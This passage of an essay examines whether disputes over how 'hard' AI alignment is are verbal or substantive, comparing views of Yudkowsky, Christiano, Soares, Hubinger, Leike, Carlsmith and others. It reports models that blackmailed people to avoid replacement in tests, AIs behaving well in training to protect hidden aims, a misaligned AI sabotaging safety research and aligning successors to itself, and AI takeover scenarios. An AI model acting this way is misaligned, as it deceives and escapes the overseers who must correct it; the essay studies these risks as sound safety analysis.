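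### Whether "hard" expresses a bedrock concept

If "hard" expressed a bedrock concept, two people could have a substantive dispute over whether alignment is hard that they couldn't state in other words. "Hard" is unlikely to express such a concept. Chalmers says that people can rarely appeal to bedrock, and gives "car" as a word for which they can't. If two people agree on everything else about an object but disagree over whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word.

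"Hard" is more like "car" or "tall" than like "ought". Some philosophers think a person becomes tall at an exact height that nobody can know. Even if they are right, two people who know a woman's exact height would learn nothing more of interest about her by discovering whether she is tall. The same would be true of an exact number of researcher-years at which a task becomes hard. What counts as tall also depends on the comparison. In Chalmers's example, Michael Jordan might be tall for an academic but not for a basketball player. Similarly, a task can be hard for a small laboratory but not for a whole industry.

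Priya and Tom could restate everything they disagreed about as claims about amounts of work, deadlines and probabilities. Even if someone means "hard" in a deeper sense, that a task needs an idea nobody has had yet, they can say so without the word, and people can disagree about whether alignment needs such an idea. To show that "hard" expressed a bedrock concept, one would have to describe two people who agreed about the work, the ideas it needs, the time and the odds, yet still disagreed about alignment itself, and it is difficult to see what that disagreement could be about.

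Other words in the debate, such as "ought" and "aim", may be closer to bedrock. Two people could agree that a project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and disagree over whether anyone ought to take that risk. This may be a bedrock moral dispute, but they could still agree about how hard alignment is. Chalmers also expects some philosophers to count concepts of mental states as bedrock, and these might include the concept of an aim, which is part of the definition of alignment. If so, people could agree about everything an AI system will do and still disagree over whether it has aims. That dispute wouldn't affect their estimate of the danger, because they would expect the same catastrophes.

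### Which of the two is really hard?

Tom might agree that, given the figures he and Priya first shared, alignment is hard (odds) but not hard (work), and still insist that they disagree. He thinks a task with poor odds is really hard, while Priya thinks real hardness depends on the work involved.

Chalmers considers this reply for other words and asks what could depend on the answer. Tom and Priya may disagree about how English speakers use "hard", which is a question for linguists. Or they may disagree about which of the two better fits people's ordinary concept of difficulty, which is a question for psychologists.

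The philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson pressed Chalmers on this point. "Is alignment hard?" seems to be a question about alignment rather than English, and such questions seem worth answering correctly. Chalmers replies that people who already know the other facts would learn only about a word from the answer, as the campers would have. He thinks it would be "fetishistic" to value this knowledge for its own sake.

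His reply is convincing for people who already agree about the work and the odds, but most people don't know enough about alignment to do so. A reader who knows only that a trusted expert called alignment hard has to find out what the expert meant by "hard" to learn anything from the claim, so the word's meaning is evidence about the expert's view of alignment.

A prize that pays out only if alignment is hard would also make the answer matter. Chalmers discusses a similar prize and observes that if everyone already agrees about the other facts, the judges can decide who wins by settling what the disputed word means. He contrasts this with a dispute over the exact position of a particle. That usually makes no practical difference either, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on it, studying language would not settle the dispute.

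Chalmers recommends asking what we need a concept for instead of asking what the thing really is. Someone deciding how many researchers to hire needs to know how much work alignment involves. Someone deciding whether to let a company build a more powerful system needs to know the odds that it will be aligned. Neither would have a reason to decide differently after learning whether English speakers use "hard" to mean that something takes a lot of work or that it is unlikely to succeed.

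## What the parties mean by "hard" and by "alignment"

Priya and Tom could settle their dispute because each had figures. Published claims about alignment seldom include figures, so readers have to infer from an author's argument what the author is measuring and what would count as success.

### What "hard" leaves out

"Hard" is a gradable adjective, meaning that one thing can be harder than another. Someone who calls an exam hard is saying that its difficulty passes some threshold. As with "tall", that threshold usually depends on what the exam is being compared with.

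The word also needs a task. An exam can be easy to pass and hard to get full marks in, so "the exam is hard" is incomplete until we know which of these the speaker means. "Alignment is hard" leaves out more, because the noun doesn't tell us who has to align which system, how well, or by when. Written out in full, the claim has this form:

difficulty (task, people, conditions) > threshold

Two people who fill in these places differently can contradict each other without disagreeing about alignment.

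Difficulty has several dimensions. A task may take long hours, rare skill, a new idea or a lot of luck. It is easy to say which of two marathons is harder, but whether a marathon is harder than a geometry proof may have no answer until someone decides how to weigh physical effort against mental effort.

### Effort and probability

Philosophers have only recently tried to say what difficulty is, mostly to explain something else, such as achievement or blame. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, asks why achievements such as running a marathon, baking a perfect soufflé and cultivating a bonsai tree are worth the effort. In her 2015 book *Achievement*, she argues that an activity is difficult to the degree that it requires intense effort. Activities require effort for different reasons, but she thinks effort is the one thing all difficult activities share. Talking in one's native language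 is complex but takes no great effort, so she doesn't count it as difficult.

Bradford also holds that a task is difficult only relative to a particular person or class of people. Climbing Everest may seem difficult for anyone because we assume the climber is human, but we can imagine an alien who would find it easy.

Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, accepts that difficulty is relative but denies that it is always a matter of effort. He may try as hard at football as Lionel Messi, yet Messi does more difficult things. The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's caprices without effort, so Bradford's account implies that playing them was no achievement for him. An Olympic dive that officials rank as more difficult may require more skill but no more effort. Von Kriegstein proposes that one kind of difficulty is a low probability of success, measured across some broad class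 of people rather than for the person performing. He means this to supplement Bradford's account, which he thinks is also partly right.

*Difficulty*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Mind*, gives counterexamples to both views. Multiplying 1237 by 1923 on paper is more difficult than multiplying 12 by 13, though a competent adult can reliably do either. Rolling a six is unlikely but not difficult. Competitors absorbed in a video game may feel no effort, yet winning is still difficult. The paper proposes instead that a task is difficult in proportion to how much of a person's capacity for deliberate mental control it takes up.

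The multiplication and die examples show that a task can take a lot of work but be likely to succeed, or take little work but be likely to fail. Hard (work) is close to Bradford's account and hard (odds) to von Kriegstein's, though neither matches exactly. Bradford is concerned with how intensely a person has to try, but a field could need thousands of years of skilled work without any of its researchers straining.

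The mismatch with von Kriegstein matters more. His probability is presumably the chance that people succeed if they try, while hard (odds) also depends on the chance that nobody seriously tries. A small hill that anyone could walk up will probably go unclimbed this year if no one cares to climb it. Similarly, someone who expects alignment to fail because nobody seriously tries can call it hard (odds) and still deny that it is especially difficult in either philosopher's sense.

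Difficulty also depends on the means available. In an example from *Difficulty*, Savitha asks George to pick up a glass of water. He tries to do it with his feet and complains that it is too difficult. She thinks this is nonsense because he could use his hands. They talk past each other until they notice that they are describing different tasks. But if George told her he had lost both arms, she would see that he was right.

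### What the pessimists call hard

Yudkowsky claims that, with the techniques they have now, people are not on course to build a very powerful AI that leaves anyone alive. He opens the list of dangers that Christiano answered in 2022 by saying what he is not calling lethally difficult: proving mathematically that a system is aligned, matching an AI's values exactly to human values, getting it to settle moral dilemmas, or making it certain not to kill everyone.

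He would settle for an AI that carries out some task large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he would accept a chance of just under 50 percent that it kills more than a billion people. Soares is willing to call an AI system safe by the same standard. Critics who tell them that alignment needn't be perfect are therefore objecting to a demand that neither of them makes.

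Yudkowsky also claims in the preamble that once people could make extinction less than nearly certain, they could probably get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. Someone who expects the risk to fall gradually as the work proceeds disagrees with him about how the difficulty is distributed, and that disagreement is substantive regardless of what either of them means by "hard".

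Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to an improvement in neural networks, the systems behind modern AI. For decades most of these networks used a mathematical function called a sigmoid, which passed training signals poorly through many layers. A much better replacement keeps a number if it is positive and turns it into zero if it is negative:

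f(x) = max(x, 0)

A schoolchild could apply this rule, but researchers took decades to discover it, test it and adopt it widely. On Yudkowsky's view, aligning a superintelligence might not take much work for someone who already knew how, but people lack the necessary ideas and the opportunity to find out which of their ideas are wrong.

He therefore means hard (odds), under three conditions: people have only present techniques, limited time, and no way to recover from failure on the first critical try. He thinks that people would work out which ideas were right if they had a century and unlimited retries, but that either the deadline or the single try would be a terrible threat on its own. Saying that better methods would make the problem easy doesn't answer him, because people don't have those methods, just as George no longer has his hands.

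When Soares denies that alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a technical level, he is comparing it with whole sciences. He thinks it might be somewhat trickier than physics, because intelligence is more complicated, or somewhat easier, because people can observe their own minds at work. He also writes that the field is neglecting the "hard bits" of alignment. The two claims are consistent because these bits are hard relative to the rest of the problem but not unusually hard by the standards of past science.

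The two leading pessimists both think the odds are poor, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky traces practically all of the danger to the first critical try. Soares agrees that people will probably have to understand general intelligence before they have worked with it for long, but says that this alone would not destroy his hope. He loses hope because people are neglecting the hard bits.

Others leave such conditions out of the word's meaning. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay from 2026, looks for one obstacle that blocks every approach to alignment, and sets aside regulation, competition between companies, geopolitics and incompetence. It lists the single critical try among the reasons the situation is dire, which it distinguishes from technical barriers to a solution. So the essay accepts the condition that Yudkowsky considers most of the difficulty, but doesn't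 count it as technical difficulty. If this were their only difference, they would disagree only about how to classify that condition.

However, the single try is harder to classify than the essay's distinction suggests. The obstacle identified in the essay is that an AI able to learn what someone wants may already be able to interfere with its own correction. Such interference matters so much because it would make some failures permanent, which is also what makes a first try critical.

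### Steam engines and sufficient techniques

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, compares how hard alignment might be with the difficulty of other projects. His scale runs from trivial to impossible, and the steps between are, in rising order, building a steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and settling P versus NP. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer that can quickly check the answers to a problem can always find them quickly too.

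The projects on this scale differ in the kind of difficulty they pose as well as the amount. Engineers improved steam engines over generations by building them and seeing how they failed. Apollo took an enormous workforce and budget, but its planners already knew the physics. P versus NP seems to need an idea that nobody has had, and hiring ten times as many mathematicians might not produce it. The last step on the scale does not correspond to any amount of effort. Saying that alignment is as hard as Apollo means that it would take a great deal of work, but leaves open how likely it is to succeed. Apollo succeeded after many test flights, and success would have been less likely if the first rocket anyone launched had needed to carry a crew to the moon and back.

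In *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses Olah's scale and defines its lower end more exactly, by whether people can check the results. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he places alignment at the trivial or steam-engine level and expects them to succeed, though he notes that they could still fail. The harder levels begin when people can no longer reliably tell from a record of what a system did whether it misbehaved.

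He also claims less than his title suggests. He thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" and worries about later ones. Even for those, he argues only that alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo programme and that little evidence so far rules this out. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. Someone who thinks alignment will probably turn out to be manageable contradicts the claim that alignment is hard, but not the claim that we can't yet rule out that it is.

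Sammy Martin turned Olah's comparison into a more detailed scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which classifies possible worlds by the technique that would be enough to align a transformative AI, one powerful enough to change the world's whole situation:

- At level 1, such systems behave acceptably without special training. At levels 2 and 3, feedback on their behaviour is enough, first from people and then with AI systems supplying more of it.
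- Level 4 needs ways to supervise work that people can't check unaided. Level 5 adds AI research assistants, and level 6 adds tools for examining what happens inside a system.
- At level 7, researchers have to experiment on dangerous systems while they can still contain them. At level 8 such experiments are useless or unsafe, so researchers need a theory in advance.
- Level 9 requires an alternative to deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, and level 10 is impossible.

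Martin defines difficulty as "the degree of complexity and effort required" to make an AI conform to human values and expectations well enough to reduce the danger from other AI. Although this definition sounds like hard (work), his levels measure how powerful a technique alignment needs. He ranks one technique above another if he expects it to solve every problem the other solves and more, and he admits that he doesn't know how hard each will be to develop. So tools for examining a system's insides, at level 6, might prove easier to build than the supervision methods at level 4.

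"Well enough" could mean that a technique works however intelligent the system becomes, or only that it aligns a system capable of making the world safer, for example by doing alignment research. Martin writes that Leike and his colleagues think nobody knows a method that meets the first standard, but that meeting the second is enough. They could agree with a pessimist that no present method would align an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence and still not call the problem hopeless.

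In *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), Martin breaks difficulty down into the design of the AI system, the tasks it must perform to reduce the danger, and the feedback needed to make it perform them as intended. Stephen McAleese had suggested plotting task difficulty and feedback complexity on separate axes. Martin prefers one scale, because people who think the world needs AI to do very demanding things also tend to think elaborate feedback is necessary. He thinks these views are connected because the more dangerous other people's AI is likely to be, the more a safe AI would have to do to protect against it.

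Combining the two hides where people disagree, though it may be convenient for ranking worlds. Suppose Lena and Tom agree that ordinary human feedback could align an AI that strengthens computer security, but not one that runs an army. Lena thinks better computer security would protect the world, and Tom thinks it would take an AI-run army. Martin's scale puts them at different levels, though they agree about what the technique can do. Their disagreement is substantive, but experiments on training methods would not settle it.

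### One name for six problems

"Alignment" varies as much as "hard". Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, lists six problems, each of which some people in the field call *the* alignment problem:

1. Preventing AI agents that develop aims of their own from taking over.
2. Making an AI system's reasoning intelligible to people.
3. Making AI systems good at the tasks that users or designers specify.
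4. Ensuring that AI strengthens people's ability to act for themselves.
5. Getting advanced AI agents to learn what humans value.
6. Ensuring that AI has good effects on society in the long run.

Making a system pursue its developers' intended aims is closest to the third problem and directly relevant to the first. It wouldn't solve the sixth, because developers can have harmful aims. One person may say that alignment is easy because chatbots now do what users ask, while another says that it is hard because markets will reward harmful uses of obedient machines. They may accept all of each other's evidence.

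Grietzer doesn't think separating the problems would end every disagreement. Many mainstream AI researchers call their progress on the third problem alignment work, while researchers worried about takeover dismiss it as relabeled product improvement. If the two problems had different names, it would be clear that both groups accept the progress. They would still disagree about whether it helps prevent a takeover, so the dispute is only partly verbal.

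Someone who treats one of the six problems as the whole problem is assuming a theory about the others. Grietzer's main example is a view he associates with Berkeley researchers in the late 2010s, that an AI agent either learns human values and is safe or lacks them and tries to take over. On that view, solving the fifth problem solves the first. He objects that complete knowledge of someone's values isn't necessary for safety, since people treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends want from life. It isn't sufficient either, because an AI could understand human values and not care about them.

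The goal of avoiding takeover can lead to very different tasks. Yudkowsky distinguishes between building an AI with exactly the right values, which could then safely rule without further human input, and building one that lacks those values but still lets people correct it. He warns that switching between the two can confuse people about whether alignment is necessarily difficult. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, quotes this warning in his notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. He agrees that the first task sounds very difficult, because its builders would have to foresee every mistake they might later want to correct. But he suspects that people who think of alignment this way judge every modest proposal by whether it would make an AI fit to rule forever.

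Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the finished essay that grew out of those notes, sets a lower standard. People fail on alignment if they lose control, meaning that AI systems seize power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. They solve it if they meet four conditions:

- They avoid such a loss of control.
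- They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence.
- They build superintelligent AI agents.
- They become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

People can escape failure without solving the alignment problem. They avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and so far they haven't built any. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control of them, but can't safely use most of their capabilities. Carlsmith hopes for a solution but would accept safety without the benefits if necessary. Someone who thinks alignment is too hard to solve may therefore think the problem is quite possible to avoid, and someone who forecasts "failure to solve alignment" isn't necessarily forecasting catastrophe.

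Carlsmith doesn't require safety to last for ever, or the same techniques to work on the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build. He doesn't require the agents to share human values either. In his notes, he allows for a superintelligence that people merely control while it does useful work. But he wants more than one safe feat from a dangerous AI, so he rejects a minimal standard associated with Yudkowsky, who imagines asking an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else.

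Yudkowsky and Carlsmith would each count some outcomes as solving alignment that the other would not. Suppose AI systems seize power but leave some people alive. Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", so if we take him literally, this counts as success. Carlsmith would call it failure. Now suppose one company gains safe use of a superintelligence when another company's system has already escaped and is about to take control. Carlsmith says that the first company has solved the problem, even though it may be too late to help. Yudkowsky would disagree, because he wants an AI that prevents such an outcome. So if the two men gave different odds of "solving alignment", nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether they expected different futures.

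### The senses side by side

The table gives each author's main sense, followed by two further senses that are easily mistaken for claims about work or odds.

| Author or sense | Task | Kind of system | Conditions assumed | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Stop others from building dangerous AI, and leave survivors | AI powerful enough to do this | Present techniques, limited time, one critical try | Odds of success |
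| Soares | Learn to aim a general intelligence | AI able to threaten the whole world | Few people working on the central parts | Understanding needed, compared with other sciences |
| Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* | Make systems behave well for the right reasons | Systems smarter than their supervisors | People can't reliably check the results | Place on Olah's scale |
| Martin, in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* | Align AI well enough to reduce the overall danger | Transformative AI | Misuse of aligned AI is a separate problem | Technique that would be enough |
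| Leike, as Martin reports him | Align an AI that can do alignment research | AI able to automate that research | The AI helps to align its successors | Whether a method is good enough for that system |
| *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* | Build a machine that learns to share a person's preferences | A machine smarter than that person | Politics and competition set aside | Technical obstacle common to all approaches |
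| Carlsmith | Keep control and gain the main benefits | Superintelligent agents | Other developers may still cause a disaster | How hard it is to control an AI's motivations |
| Required reliability | Keep the chance of catastrophe below a chosen limit | Any dangerous AI | The limit depends on what people will tolerate | How small the chance of failure must be |
| Failure by default | Keep an AI aligned as its abilities grow | AI that has become much more capable | Nobody solves the central technical problems | Whether alignment breaks down without special effort |

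## Three exchanges with the disputed words removed

People who argue in print about alignment usually give their reasons, so a reader can remove the word "hard" from the argument and see what they still disagree about. But the reader could invent an agreement by choosing convenient interpretations, so a claim should count as agreed only if both authors have accepted it in their own words.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on capability amplification

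In 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's capability amplification scheme, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Developers using the scheme would start with weak AI agents they trusted and combine many of them into a group that could solve problems no single member could. They would then train a stronger agent to imitate the group, combine many copies of that agent, and so on. Christiano thought AI systems become misaligned only when something in the process pushes them that way, and he hoped to avoid every such push.

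Yudkowsky called the scheme's difficulties "quite severe". Christiano denied that they were "difficult" in the sense that a typical open problem in computer science is. Without these words and their synonyms, the two men still agree on a good deal:

- A group of aligned agents may not be aligned. Yudkowsky imagines good people who each follow rules for writing symbols and together run a program that none of them understands, so their goodness has no effect on what it does. Christiano agrees that "even if the agents are aligned, they can implement unaligned optimization".
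- An AI system can do what its developers asked and also do something harmful that they fail to notice. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while secretly sending phone signals. He thinks an exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid the problem. Christiano agrees, but doesn't find exact imitation "plausible" and plans to solve the problem in other ways.
- Imitating something exactly can take more ability than outperforming it. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but need pencil and paper to imitate one. Christiano's reply begins "Totally agree".
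- The method mustn't make AI much slower. Yudkowsky could accept a system that ran about 20 times slower, but not one that ran a million times slower. Christiano is stricter, and thinks "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed".

Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree about whether a group of limited agents can do advanced research while its members understand what they are doing. Yudkowsky described an agent that starts the day knowing arithmetic, learns algebra by evening and is then shut down. He didn't see how any number of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus, unless they were blindly running a program that did the thinking for them. He wasn't even sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. Christiano thought such groups could do things he considered more demanding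 than Yudkowsky's example. He called this "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then test them.

Another disagreement is about the chances of solving two research problems. One is getting a smarter agent to recognise when a weaker agent's action has harmful side effects, and the other is making an agent behave acceptably even in the worst cases. Christiano said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either were impossible, but he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. Yudkowsky doesn't call the underlying problem impossible either. He thinks problems of this kind would together add about two years to the development of a safe system. That isn't much work by the standards of science, but the delay could be fatal if a less careful team needed only one year.

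The two men also disagreed about a calculation. Yudkowsky had understood Christiano to be proposing that developers train a million AI systems to predict what a human would say, and use real humans to catch the ones that cheat. Suppose a cheat gives a false message a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. It has to take that probability away from the honest messages, so each real human answer counts very slightly against it. After a million checks, the odds that it is honest have fallen to this fraction of what they were:

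(1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the cheat would take about seven million checks, and Yudkowsky doubled this to allow for cheats that survive by lucky guessing. Each check takes a person a day, so 14 million checks would take about 38,000 years of human thought. Christiano's best guess was that a fixed number of checks for each cheat would be enough. One of them was presumably wrong about the mathematics, but the error matters little because Christiano had already become pessimistic about using so many predictors.

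That was one of several places where Yudkowsky criticised a scheme that Christiano had abandoned or never held. Yudkowsky warned at the start that he might be criticising a "potentially straw misunderstanding", and Christiano agreed with most of what he said about the problems but said he had misdescribed Christiano's beliefs. To this extent they were like Aidan and Evan in the pub, who were each right about a different election, because Yudkowsky and Christiano used "capability amplification" to refer to somewhat different schemes.

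Near the end, Yudkowsky writes that his objections amount to saying that the scheme doesn't merely need further insights, but can't produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". He then says, more mildly, that he doesn't think it works "in the present state". Christiano replies, "On this point, we agree", and explains that nobody claims to have finished. He is agreeing only with the milder claim. If a reader took him to accept the stronger one, the agreement would be what Koch calls merely verbal.

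Christiano also says he doesn't understand exactly how hard Yudkowsky expects the problems to be. His impression is "just about as hard as solving alignment from scratch", but he isn't clear why. He grants that the problems are difficult in the sense that people will have to make progress to solve them. He also thinks rival approaches, including MIRI's research into the theory of agents, would run into most of the same problems. Yudkowsky admits that he can't point to any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI, and recommends giving Christiano as much money as he can use. So they agree that Christiano's research should be funded, but expect different things from it.

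The dispute is substantive. Christiano had already separated the senses of "difficult", and without the word the two sides still disagree about whether groups of limited agents can do advanced research safely. Some of the remaining argument came from confusion about the scheme, which a clearer description could have resolved.

### Barnett and MIRI on human values

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should think alignment is easier than they once did. His evidence was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Yudkowsky replied beneath the essay that this shouldn't make anyone "much more hopeful". He compared GPT-4's abilities to better ball bearings for a perpetual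 motion machine, which would be useful parts but have nothing to do with why such machines don't work.

The words to remove here are "human values" and the phrases built on them, such as "value specification". The argument then separates into claims about three different things:

1. The system can state what people value.
2. Developers can write down a function that captures what people value, meaning a rule that scores any outcome and that they could give to a machine as its goal.
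3. The system is moved by what people value.

Nobody in the exchange disputed the first claim, though they spent a long time on it. Barnett wrote that MIRI's researchers "never thought the problem was about getting AI to merely understand human values". Yudkowsky still answered as if Barnett had accused him of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and said he had not thought this at any time since 1996. Barnett had to repeat that he agreed.

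Barnett and MIRI didn't dispute the third claim either. Barnett wrote, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value." He added in the comments that nobody had solved getting an AI to care, which seemed to him the hard part. So his essay doesn't argue that alignment is easy, though a reader could easily think it does.

Bensinger did argue about the third claim with another commenter. He said that training gives an AI true beliefs more reliably than good aims, because a false belief tends to cause mistakes in many subjects, while an AI with bad aims can be just as good at astrophysics. The commenter answered that developers can penalise bad behaviour during training just as they penalise wrong answers. Bensinger replied that an AI with an unrelated aim might work out that behaving well would serve that aim, and training would then have nothing to penalise. They disagree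 substantively about whether good behaviour in training predicts later behaviour, but Barnett took no side.

The disagreement between Barnett and MIRI was about the second claim. Barnett distinguished it from the first because a system that understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked, so he thought developers could soon ask its successors whether an outcome was good and use the answers as the function. He expected this solution to be "adequate", by which he meant "about as good as humans".

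Soares didn't dispute that GPT-4 could judge outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person, but he denied that this would be enough. In his view, the task is to pick out something that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it with all its power. When Barnett presumed that ordinary people can do this, Soares answered, "Nope! At least, not directly." Very careful people might manage it indirectly, by having the machine work out what people would endorse after long reflection. But if the machine consulted GPT-4's imitation of human reflection instead, small errors in the imitation could grow into large differences in the outcome.

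With "adequate" also removed, Barnett and Soares agree about how good GPT-4's judgements are but still have a substantive disagreement about whether it would be safe to let a far more powerful machine act on judgements of that quality. One commenter supported Soares by arguing that a short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody would think this solved much. Another replied that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model could be built into the machine and share all of the machine's knowledge.

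Settling this in Barnett's favour wouldn't make Soares much more optimistic, because he regards choosing what to aim for as less than a fifth of the problem. He did tell Barnett that he didn't expect a model trained only on text written before 1991 to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" when asked what superintelligent machines should do. Under that proposal, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Soares admitted that his prediction would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

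The remaining disagreement is about what MIRI meant in its earlier texts. Barnett thinks MIRI considered it hard both to write down the function and to get an AI to care about it. He cites a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse telling an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, and Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about, which sounds like the second claim and not the third.

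There is also evidence on the other side, some of which Barnett quotes himself. MIRI wrote in a research agenda that building a system that can figure out the intended goals isn't enough, because its builders must also make it pursue them. Soares pointed to the summary of his own paper on value learning, where he made the same point. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early, but said they had never thought poor language skills were a large part of what made alignment hard.

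Barnett seems right that the earlier texts presented a badly chosen goal as a serious danger. But GPT-4 hasn't necessarily removed the danger they described, because some of the passages he quotes require a function that captures human values completely, which is more than the judgement of an ordinary person. What the texts meant is a factual question, since historians could look for further evidence. The answer would help us decide how far to trust MIRI's record, but we would learn nothing new about AI systems from it. Barnett himself says it "matters far more what their arguments are right now".

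The dispute is partly verbal. Barnett used "human values" mainly for what people say when asked, while Soares used it for what people would endorse after a great deal of reflection. A year later Barnett said that he had been careless with his language but hadn't changed his mind. He restated his point, saying that present language models usually do what their users intend, whereas in about 2015 people worried that an AI would follow a flawed goal literally. This claim is about what systems do, rather than what they can say or what motivates them. A pessimist could accept it about present systems without expecting a better future.

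### Hubinger and Leike on what remains to be done

Leike published his essay in January 2026, two months after Hubinger's. Hubinger thanks Leike for discussing or commenting on an earlier version of his own, though neither essay is a reply to the other. Their titles seem to conflict over whether alignment is "hard" or "solvable". This is what they wrote on the questions underneath:

| Question | Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* | Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* |
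|---|---|---|
| How aligned are present models? | Most are "pretty well aligned" | Newer ones are "a lot more aligned" than those of six months before |
| Have developers had to supervise systems that they can't understand? | "No, not really!" | They are still working "on easy mode" |
| Can people check a superhuman system's work as they check work now? | "You cannot reliably do that" | Many present approaches "won't work the same way" |
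| Does anyone know how to align such a system? | The problem is "unsolved" | "To this day it is an unsolved problem" |
| Should AI systems take over much of the research? | "A very good plan" | A system able to do it is "in sight" |
| Does that leave people with work to do? | They still need to work on "the hard parts" | "We have to actually keep doing the work" |

The answers about present models are less alike than they look, because a model can be much more aligned than its predecessor and still not be well aligned. Leike's evidence comes mostly from a test in which one AI system tries to tempt another into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it is about to be shut down, and a third judges the result. He calls this test very imperfect but the best available. In some tests, early models had blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. After Anthropic added training aimed at this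 kind of behaviour, it "went to essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike also considers whether models behave better because they recognise the test. Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the model became less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Both men can therefore accept that present models behave well in tests, with some doubt about how much can be learned from the tests.

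Hubinger remains worried about three ways training could produce a misaligned system. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from training larger and larger models on text alone at 5–10 percent. He gave a 10–15 percent chance that later training, which rewards models for good results, would bring out a misaligned character the model had learned to imitate. His largest estimate, 20–25 percent, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. A system that is good at these tasks has reasons to gather money and influence, and it may behave well in training only to protect its own aims.

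By late 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5 percent. He thought developers had hardly encountered the third danger and had encountered only an easy version of the second, because the misaligned characters they found were bad at hiding. Even the highest of his 2024 figures add up to only 50 percent. He could therefore call alignment hard without thinking these dangers would probably lead to catastrophe, so "hard" in this essay doesn't mean hard (odds).

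Leike gives no figures for the odds. He agrees that nobody has solved how to supervise systems whose work people can't understand, and he reports little progress in 2025 on hard tasks where there is no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one. He is optimistic because he thinks people can leave this problem to a trusted AI system that does research.

Restated without "hard", "solved" and "solvable", both titles say that nobody yet knows how to align systems more capable than people. Hubinger's adds that finding out may take an enormous effort, and Leike's adds that there is now a plausible way to find out. Neither man rejects what the other's title says, so the apparent disagreement between the titles is entirely verbal.

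Leike and Hubinger still disagree about what people can leave to the AI researcher. Leike writes that people "aren't confronted with this problem directly", because a human-level system would be doing work they understand. Hubinger thinks that aligning the AI researcher "might require solving some of the hard problems" first. He also expects the handover to be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. If they haven't worked on those problems, he says, they won't know what they are automating or how well it is going. A company in a race also might not have time to wait for the AI researcher's answers.

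In a comment beneath his essay, Hubinger describes another danger. A misaligned AI system that couldn't take over the world could still sabotage safety research and help design its successor, which it might align to itself instead of to people. Leike's requirement that people be able to trust the AI researcher would rule this out, so the two disagree about how hard it will be to establish that trust. This disagreement is substantive, and it affects what a company should do now. On Leike's view, the company can put most of its effort into building the AI researcher, while Hubinger also wants people to work directly on methods for systems whose behaviour they can't check.

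The quotations in the table give some protection against the objection that all this agreement comes from reading both men generously. Another check is whether a generous reading can make them agree completely. Leike's "keep doing the work" could be read to mean that people should work directly on aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger wants, but one of Leike's headings is "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly". The two therefore still disagree about what people can leave to AI.

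The pessimists do not share the agreement about present models. Hubinger writes that if he had to choose between the extrapolated volitions of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and of an average human, he would "probably pick Claude". In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky replied that Claude had gone "not more than one millionth" of the way to equalling the human.

Removing the term "extrapolated volition" resolves part of this disagreement. Evan Hubinger explained that he expected Claude to defer to some reasonable way of working out what humans would want. Another commenter objected that a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better. Yudkowsky conceded that if the procedure could consult humanity, adding 30 bits of information to Claude might be enough for it to match a human. But he thought 31 bits would do the same for GPT-2, a primitive language model from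 2019, so on his view Claude's training would have contributed almost nothing.

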